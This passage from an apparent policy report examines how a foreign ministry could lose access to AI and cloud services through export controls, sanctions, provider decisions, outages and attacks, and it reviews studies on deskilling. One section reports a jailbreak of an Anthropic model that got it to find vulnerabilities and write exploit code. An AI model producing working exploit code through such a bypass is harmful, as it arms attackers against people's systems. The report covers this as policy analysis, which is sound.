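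Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Commerce gave. The first is a power in the 2018 act to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is BIS's power to require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the second ground odd because Commerce used a provision about a short list of countries to restrict people from every country. Commerce also did not explain which military intelligence uses it had in mind.

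A more basic doubt is whether someone who uses a model remotely receives an export at all. Rozenshtein goes through three things the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** They are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the safeguards, but not its customers.
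- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. It does not include a summary of measles cases. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two.
- **Access itself.** BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown.

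In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

An earlier US rule on AI models would have treated allies better. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to cover the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and it gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June 2026 order had no published criteria and initially no exceptions for allies.

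On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so doubts about the order's legality did not keep either model online. Such doubts do little to help customers if their provider complies within hours.

### Two accounts of the bypass

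The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, traces the order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has given the fullest public account of the government's case. In that account, as Rozenshtein recounts it, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks says that Anthropic refused and put its consumer product before safety. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

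Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. On 30 June, the company added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

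If that comparison is right, the order could not have kept the capability from China, which already had it in a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. However, Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. It doesn't show that officials were insincere on 12 June, when they had a warning from a large company with close ties to Anthropic and little time to check it.

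Officials may also have acted because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Tech Policy Press mentions a report of this fear, which would help explain the reference to foreign military intelligence, but the report has only one source.

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and those requests then go to Claude Opus 4.8. When service returned, customers therefore had a somewhat more restrictive model than before.

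### Was it a "kill switch"?

Rozenshtein uses "kill switch" for the order's practical effect, which was that one government turned off a model for the whole world. In Europe, the phrase usually means a weapon that Washington could use against its allies. The case is much better evidence that one government can turn off a model worldwide than that Washington could use this as a weapon against its allies.

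French politicians saw the order as proof of the second. Philippe Latombe, who had questioned American cloud companies about data access a month earlier, said the order refuted those who claimed Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French AI company Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

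The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the order illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the order "another wake-up call".

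Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that nobody aimed the order at Europe. Reports suggest that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, Americans included. When that failed, they needed a legal power they could use immediately, and he finds no good alternative to export controls:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It also has an exception for informational materials, which Anthropic could have invoked.
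- The Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce or prioritise things, not to take a product off the market.
- No American agency can recall AI software in the way that regulators recall a medicine.

Export controls, by contrast, were ready to use, but they treat Americans and foreigners differently. Christakis compares them with the 1990s rules that restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans could use it freely. He therefore sees the distinction by nationality as a by-product of the legal tool. He still criticises it because it shut out a French hospital's security team but did not apply to an American criminal.

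His point about the first request is strong, and it is consistent with Sacks's account that the government wanted the model fixed or withdrawn. His argument that Americans also lost access is weaker, since they lost it only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic's privacy policy has since been changed to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic could check these reliably, a similar order in future could cut off everyone except American customers. A foreign ministry would be particularly easy to identify.

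The exemptions of 26 June also favoured US organisations. Commerce let selected partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners. This shows that Washington put domestic organisations first when it had to choose, but not that it planned to pressure anyone else.

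Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reaches a similar conclusion for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington. He calls the order a "kneejerk response" and says that the United States has less self-destructive ways to coerce allies than shutting down its most profitable companies' services. That makes a deliberate, lasting cut-off less likely, but it is less reassuring about hasty decisions, since the commercial cost did not prevent this one. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance broke in 2013, expects the order to damage the administration's campaign to export American AI.

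### What the order says about capability and intent

The order showed that the US government can, with one letter, make a leading AI company withdraw a model worldwide the same evening, with no warning to customers or allies. Depriving Europe of all American AI for months would be harder, and the order did not show that Washington could do it. The legal theory would be much the same, but the government would have to send letters to several companies and force the withdrawal of models that hospitals and businesses use every day. It would meet more resistance, probably including a long fight in court.

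There is much less evidence about intent. No public evidence shows that Washington demanded anything from a foreign government in return for access. Some observers suspect that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Both facts are consistent with that suspicion, although the second is also consistent with the government responding to one report about one model. Even if the order was meant to punish Anthropic, foreign customers could still lose a service over a dispute that has nothing to do with them.

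A buyer also has to consider that intentions can change while the capability remains. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a comparison with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and this possibility was enough to make its European allies spend billions on their own system, Galileo. The US government has the same concern about its own suppliers. Just Security quotes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 under which no company may be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable AI systems that allied governments depended on.

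Other host states could act similarly. Christakis notes that European authorities would also have come under pressure if they had received a credible warning about a dangerous model. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that China might act after an attack on Chinese interests with a Chinese model. Using a domestic provider therefore does not remove the risk of a stop order, but the ministry's own government would have good reason to exempt the ministry or warn it beforehand.

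The ministry's attack tree gives a 5% yearly chance of a stop order and assumes that such an order stops the whole service. The June order stopped only the newest models, so it needs a separate branch. Suppose the chance of losing a particular model this way is 20% a year, which is pessimistic given one such order in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If there is a 10% chance that no other model from the same provider can do the work, the new branch adds a 2% yearly risk and raises the probability at the root from 16.0% to 17.7%. The increase is small only if the ministry has already tested an older model on its own files. Such testing would not help if the next order covered all of the provider's models.

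### Access rules since July

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful new models. It required a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

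The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary only in name, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. When Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic, the company promised the government early access to important new models, dedicated staff and computing power.

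In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people who said that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The denial may describe the law correctly, but a company that waits for approval after such a request behaves much as it would under a licensing system. The think tank's criticism is partisan in tone, but the GPT-5.6 launch supports its main point.

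Foreign customers cannot judge the system because the framework is secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported its completion in August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) found that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

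A review before release disrupts most foreign customers less than the June order did, because they may have to wait for a new model but don't lose one they already use. GPT-5.6 was delayed by about two weeks. The wait matters more to cyber defenders, because an attacker with the newest model could find flaws in a hospital's software before the hospital's team can look for them.

Allies have therefore asked for access on better terms. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), a report from The Next Web. The leaders of the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partner" scheme in June. Later that month, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, after France received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. Roberto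 Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, also wanted guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners writes that this was his main request and that he did not get even an informal promise.

Reiners adds that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 talks. But the news report he links to is from 13 June, before the talks, and Commerce lifted the Anthropic controls on 30 June. The new framework may well be stricter than what came before, but it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check.

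The newest American rule on remote access covers chips rather than models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 15 November 2026, with immediate effect. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes two main requirements. Data centres abroad that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. Sales of chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need additional licences, which BIS will consider case by case.

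This rule does not target a European hospital that sends prompts to an American model. It could indirectly affect a ministry in Brazil or Malaysia if a local data centre has to wait for chips or a cloud company asks more questions about its customers. The rule also does not settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export, so the legal dispute over the June order could recur with the next order.

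## Other ways a customer can lose the service

The June 2026 order withdrew two models from every customer at once. Sanctions instead forbid companies to deal with particular people or organisations, and leave everyone else's service running. A provider can also drop a customer for its own reasons. Technical faults or drone strikes can stop a service that neither the provider nor its government wanted to withdraw.

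### Sanctions

On 6 February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions against Karim Khan, then the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. American companies risk fines if they provide technology to a sanctioned person, and their staff risk up to twenty years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

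Accounts differ on who disconnected him. Microsoft told Danish media that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. In the same statement, it mentioned "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" without saying who did it. In February 2026, Hugh Milward of Microsoft told British MPs that the decision had been the court's, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When one MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and Khan was cut off, Milward replied, "We did," and added that the ICC can switch its own users on and off. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, however, Microsoft cancelled the address.

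Both sides agree that the court kept its service and that the prosecutor lost his account because of an American sanction. If Milward is right, staff can lose access without the provider doing anything, because a customer may disconnect them itself to avoid the risk of breaking the law.

By August 2026 the sanctions had grown to cover nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors and Khan, by then the former chief prosecutor (Just Security, *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself and gave it and its supporters a six-month ultimatum (Anderson, 2026, *US sanctions against the ICC*). Observers had expected such a step to bring the court to a halt. The court's prosecutors store and review evidence on American cloud services and use AI to help sort what witnesses and organisations submit.

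It is unclear how much American software the court still uses. In September, a defence lawyer there said that Microsoft had ended its cooperation with the court, according to Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026). That article relays a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, which rests on the lawyer's word alone. On the day of the sanctions, the US Treasury issued a licence that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a Dutch newspaper that had obtained a comment from the State Department. The licence has no end date, though the Treasury can ordinarily revoke such licences at any time. The court therefore depends on the permission of a government that is trying to stop its work for any American software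 it still uses.

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because of EU sanctions. The EU had sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Nayara complained that it could no longer reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It went to the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to Nayara's account in WorldECR (2025).

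Reports differ on when the interruption began. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates it to the Monday of the court notice, while Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) says only that it followed the sanctions. The interruption therefore lasted between two and twelve days. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The company cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a storage shortage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The extent of the damage from losing the software is unknown.

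Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft, an American company, cut off an Indian customer because of a European law, so orders from states other than the host state can also stop a service. A global provider will usually obey the law of any market that is too valuable to leave. The Delhi court had some influence for the same reason, since Microsoft also does business in India. The case ended without a ruling on whether EU law had required the suspension, and the court left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred.

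Milward's main reassurance to the MPs was that a company that willingly cut off customers would not stay in business for long, and that technology is one of America's greatest exports. This is a good argument that Britain as a whole won't be cut off, but it is much weaker for a single customer, because losing one court or one refinery costs Microsoft almost nothing compared with a criminal penalty. An allied country's health ministry is an unlikely target for sanctions, but a court, a defence ministry or a state energy company is a more likely one.

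### Decisions by the provider

Microsoft withdrew some services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry without a government order. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Fifty days later, Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with other services, such as cybersecurity.

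Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the company had examined its own financial records, documents and messages, not the customer's data. Encryption or confidential computing would not have protected the unit from this decision, because a provider can see from its billing records how much storage and which AI services a customer uses. The decision shows that a provider can enforce its own rules against the armed forces of a close American ally.

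Providers also exclude whole groups of customers. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies in which Chinese owners directly or indirectly hold more than half the shares, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, which is close to the argument European governments make about American clouds. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore lost its right to use Claude even though its own conduct had not changed. The rule could also affect a ministry if the local firm that builds its application has a Chinese parent.

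A provider can also cut off a customer because of commercial rivalry. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf could still get some capacity through other suppliers, but it had to find this while customers were using its product.

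The most ordinary way to lose a model is for the provider to retire it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT model menu when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface kept access to GPT-4o throughout. Business customers generally get more warning, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Sixty days may be enough for the health ministry to switch to the successor, but not to repeat months of tests on old case files. An older model may also be useful as a backup, as it was when the June order removed only the newest models.

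Changes to prices or limits can make a service unusable without ending it. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for subscribers in addition to its existing limits. A ministry on such a plan might use up its allowance in the first days of an outbreak, when it has far more files than usual. This is one reason to buy reserved capacity under a contract.

### Outages and physical attacks

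On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in many countries for about fifteen hours. In Britain, it affected Lloyds Bank and the tax authority. According to Amazon, two automated processes interfered with each other and left a widely used database without a valid internet address. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but systems that depended on the database took most of the day to recover.

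AI services have faults of their own. In June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's accelerator servers from the network, and ChatGPT and the company's programming interface had problems for much of a day. An application can also fail while its model is working, because it relies on another company's login service or database. In the same way, a problem with a database in Virginia stopped customers in Britain from using their bank, though they had no obvious reason to expect that it could.

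Physical attacks have done far more lasting damage. On 1 March 2026, early in the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking, payment and delivery services in the region failed. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*), then confirmed the drone strikes late on 2 March (Fortune (2026)). The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

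AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can stand in for one another. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this arrangement failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. In the UAE, two of the three zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two.

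On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. The whole Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026)). AWS said the damage there exceeded what its services are designed to withstand, even those spread over several zones (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data that was still accessible. AWS promised only an update on restoration in the following months.

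A customer in Bahrain that kept every copy of its data in the country, whether from habit or to satisfy a rule on data location, was in the worst position. A domestic company's data centre would have been no stronger. But Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, so a foreign provider can attract attacks because of its home country's wars.

### What a promise of 99.9% covers

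Cloud contracts usually express reliability as a percentage of time. A promise of 99.9% allows the service to be down for 0.1% of the year, or 8.76 hours.

| Promised availability | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |

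The promise covers one service, but the ministry may need several at once. If its application, cloud platform and model are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three work together 99.7% of the time, which raises the allowed downtime to about 26 hours a year.

A provider that breaks the promise normally owes a discount on a later bill, called a service credit. Fifteen hours of downtime in October would reduce that month's availability to 98.0%. Under a common scale, the credit would be 25% of the month's charge for the affected service, so a ministry that pays €20,000 a month would get €5,000. The credit is usually the only remedy for missing the availability target, even if the outage costs the ministry far more.

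The exclusions matter more than the percentage. Microsoft's standard terms for its online services exclude failures caused by factors outside its reasonable control, such as war and government action. Amazon's terms exclude such events in similar language, along with downtime after it has suspended a customer's account. The drone strikes, the sanctions and the June order would therefore fall outside an ordinary availability promise. A provider could withdraw a model for 18 days on a government's order and still report that it had met a 99.9% target, which would otherwise allow that much downtime only over 49 years.

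### How each kind of loss ends

The ministry can often wait out an outage, because the provider wants the service back as much as the ministry does and its engineers are working to restore it. After a legal withdrawal, the engineers are not allowed to restore the service, even though nothing is broken. The ministry has to wait for a government, a court or the provider's lawyers, none of whom has to give a date.

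| Cause | Who loses the service | What ends the loss | Would a second American provider help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Everyone who depends on the failed system | Repair, usually within a day | Yes, unless both rely on the same cloud |
| Physical attack | Customers of the damaged sites | Moving elsewhere, or rebuilding | Yes, if its servers are far away |
| Sanctions | The named person or organisation | A licence, a court or the end of the sanctions | Hardly ever |
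| Export control on one company's model | Foreign customers, perhaps everyone | A licence or the end of the control | Yes, unless the order covers it too |
| Provider's own rules | Customers the rules exclude | A change by the customer or the provider | Often, if its rules differ |
| Retired model | Everyone who uses it | Nothing; customers must switch | Yes, after testing |

The ministry's attack tree gives a long outage a probability of 1% a year. That is much too low if "long" means a working day, since AWS and OpenAI each had such an outage in 2025. Raising the estimate to 20% would increase the probability at the root from 16.0% to 30.4%, but in most of the extra bad years the ministry would lose only a day's work.

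Expected downtime, the probability multiplied by the duration, gives a better comparison. A 20% chance of a fifteen-hour outage gives the ministry an average of three hours of downtime a year. A 5% chance of a stop order that lasts 18 days, like the June one, gives about 22 hours. If the order lasted six months, the average would be 219 hours. The stop order is less likely than the outage but causes more expected downtime, because nobody is obliged to end it quickly.

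A second contract helps mainly with outages. Two providers that each achieved 99.9% availability and failed independently would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year on average, but an order that covered both would harm the ministry as much as if it had only one provider.

A provider from outside the United States may also refuse to serve a customer. In September 2026, before the United States sanctioned the ICC as a whole, the Dutch cloud and email company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions, according to *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) in the Russian trade publication CNews. Lawyers call it overcompliance when a company does more than the law requires because the penalty for a mistake is so high. The Dutch government had been talking to the court's suppliers since at least December 2025 to prevent this. A small European provider may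 depend on American banks, customers or software, and it has less money for lawyers than Microsoft. The ministry should find out about these ties before it relies on such a company as its second provider.

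## How reliance can weaken a country's own capability

When an AI service stops, the damage depends on what its customers can still do without it. Critics of foreign AI services argue that long reliance erodes this ability in several steps. As institutions adopt the foreign service, domestic suppliers lose revenue and the chance to learn from how customers use AI. Specialists then move abroad or never train in the first place. The institutions' staff lose practice at the work the AI now does. The institutions also increasingly tailor their software to one provider, which makes leaving more expensive every year.

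No study has followed a country through all these steps. Researchers have measured some of them, usually in other settings, and the rest are supported only by argument. Staff would lose practice even if the AI service were domestic. Relying on a foreign provider makes that loss more dangerous because another government can cut off the service, and it also takes revenue away from domestic companies.

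### Domestic suppliers and specialists

Even the first step, adoption by governments, is hard to measure. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) notes that states publicise the models they build but often keep their purchases confidential. One exception is the Australian government's 12-month agreement with OpenAI.

Cloud computing gives a better idea of what happens to domestic suppliers. The market research company Synergy Research found that European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, then stabilised. But the market grew about sixfold between 2017 and 2024, so these companies' revenue roughly tripled. The fall in market share is well measured, but nobody knows how much more they would have grown without American competition.

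Reliance on foreign AI services may deprive domestic developers of usage data, but this has not yet been demonstrated. A developer with few customers sees few of the mistakes and unusual requests that would show it what to fix. However, a ministry may forbid every provider, domestic or foreign, from training on its prompts. A domestic developer would then gain revenue from the ministry but little data.

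Reliance on AI may leave a country with fewer specialists. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites early studies in which job prospects weakened for junior workers relative to senior colleagues in occupations more exposed to AI. The paper theorizes that if juniors have less access to good mentors and firms, fewer of them will become experts, and the country could eventually run short of the expertise that makes AI useful. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* makes a similar argument about a whole generation. The studies measured the change in employment, but AI may not be its only cause, and the shortage of experts is still a prediction.

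A lack of domestic capability can also lead a country to rely on foreign AI. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. If a country never had enough specialists, researchers surveying it years later could easily mistake that shortage for a loss caused by reliance.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in the study is an image-recognition system, not a language model, and it marks suspicious spots on the screen.

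Four Polish clinics introduced this AI at the end of 2021 and then used it only on certain dates. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000, although the true drop could plausibly be from 16 to 105.

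The study used existing records, and its second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and their total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this extra work might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

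The clinics' results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without help before it was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had become worse only at working alone, the rate with AI should have been higher than before. A change in patients or workload, or a general decline in attention, would explain both figures.

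Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom performed few examinations after the AI period.

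The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But their margin of error allows a substantial loss, with experienced doctors falling to about 23%. The last phase also covers many examinations for most doctors, so its average could hide a dip in the first days. A hospital that has just lost its AI service would need its doctors' skills most during those days.

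Other studies give little support for a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which unaided detection rates held steady after clinics introduced AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical AI, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

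### Skills in office work

A ministry's analysts and translators mostly use chatbots. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots affect people's own problem-solving. In the largest experiment, participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. After about ten minutes with GPT-5, its users solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it.

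The loss was concentrated among users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated may have preferred hints. They also earned nothing for correct answers and were tested immediately after losing access to the AI, so some of the drop may be due to annoyance or a lack of effort rather than lost skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles.

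Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, collected results that point in both directions:

| People and task | While they had AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 school pupils, mathematics, ordinary chatbot | Practice grades 48% higher | Exam grades 17% lower |
| The same experiment, tutor that gave hints | Better practice grades | Little or no loss |
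| 52 programmers learning a new software library | No significant gain in speed | Quiz score about 50%, against 67% without AI |
| Undergraduates studying new material | More enjoyment of the task | Higher test scores, also a week later |
| 133 patent lawyers over three months | Better drafts, especially from juniors | Better work from seniors, no average gain for juniors |
| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | Part of the gain remained during outages |

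Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Coach not crutch* that people who practised writing with AI scored higher on a test the next day.

In most of these cases, people who used AI to understand something kept or improved their skill, while those who had it do the work learned less. The school experiment is the strongest evidence for this, because the researchers decided which pupils got hints. The finding is a concern for a ministry that mainly wants finished summaries, because its staff would be having AI do the work. But the pupils and programmers were still learning, and an experienced epidemiologist, who already has the skill, might lose it much more slowly.

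Hardly any study covers more than a few months. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, used records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 people on a competitive programming website. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for typical traces of its use, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, stronger traces were associated with slightly slower improvement among ordinary users, a difference of about 6% of their average gain. There was no clear link among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among newer contestants, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better team results. Yao's suggested explanation, which the data fit but do not prove, is that the contests select people who learn from AI instead of letting it do their practice.

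### The cost of switching

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year. It blamed technical differences between clouds and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. The claim that switching barriers keep customers with their provider is well supported for clouds, because the CMA found specific barriers as well as a low switching rate, which alone could mean that customers are satisfied.

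Moving off a foreign cloud can take years, as France's health data platform shows. In November 2020, the health minister promised to take the platform off Microsoft's cloud within two years. Its new French host should have it running by early 2027. The government also had to find a suitable host and settle its requirements, so not all of the delay was technical.

Regulation is lowering some of these costs. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud customer can start a switch with at most two months' notice. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge switching fees, including egress fees. A ministry that switches would still have to rewrite its software and retrain its staff.

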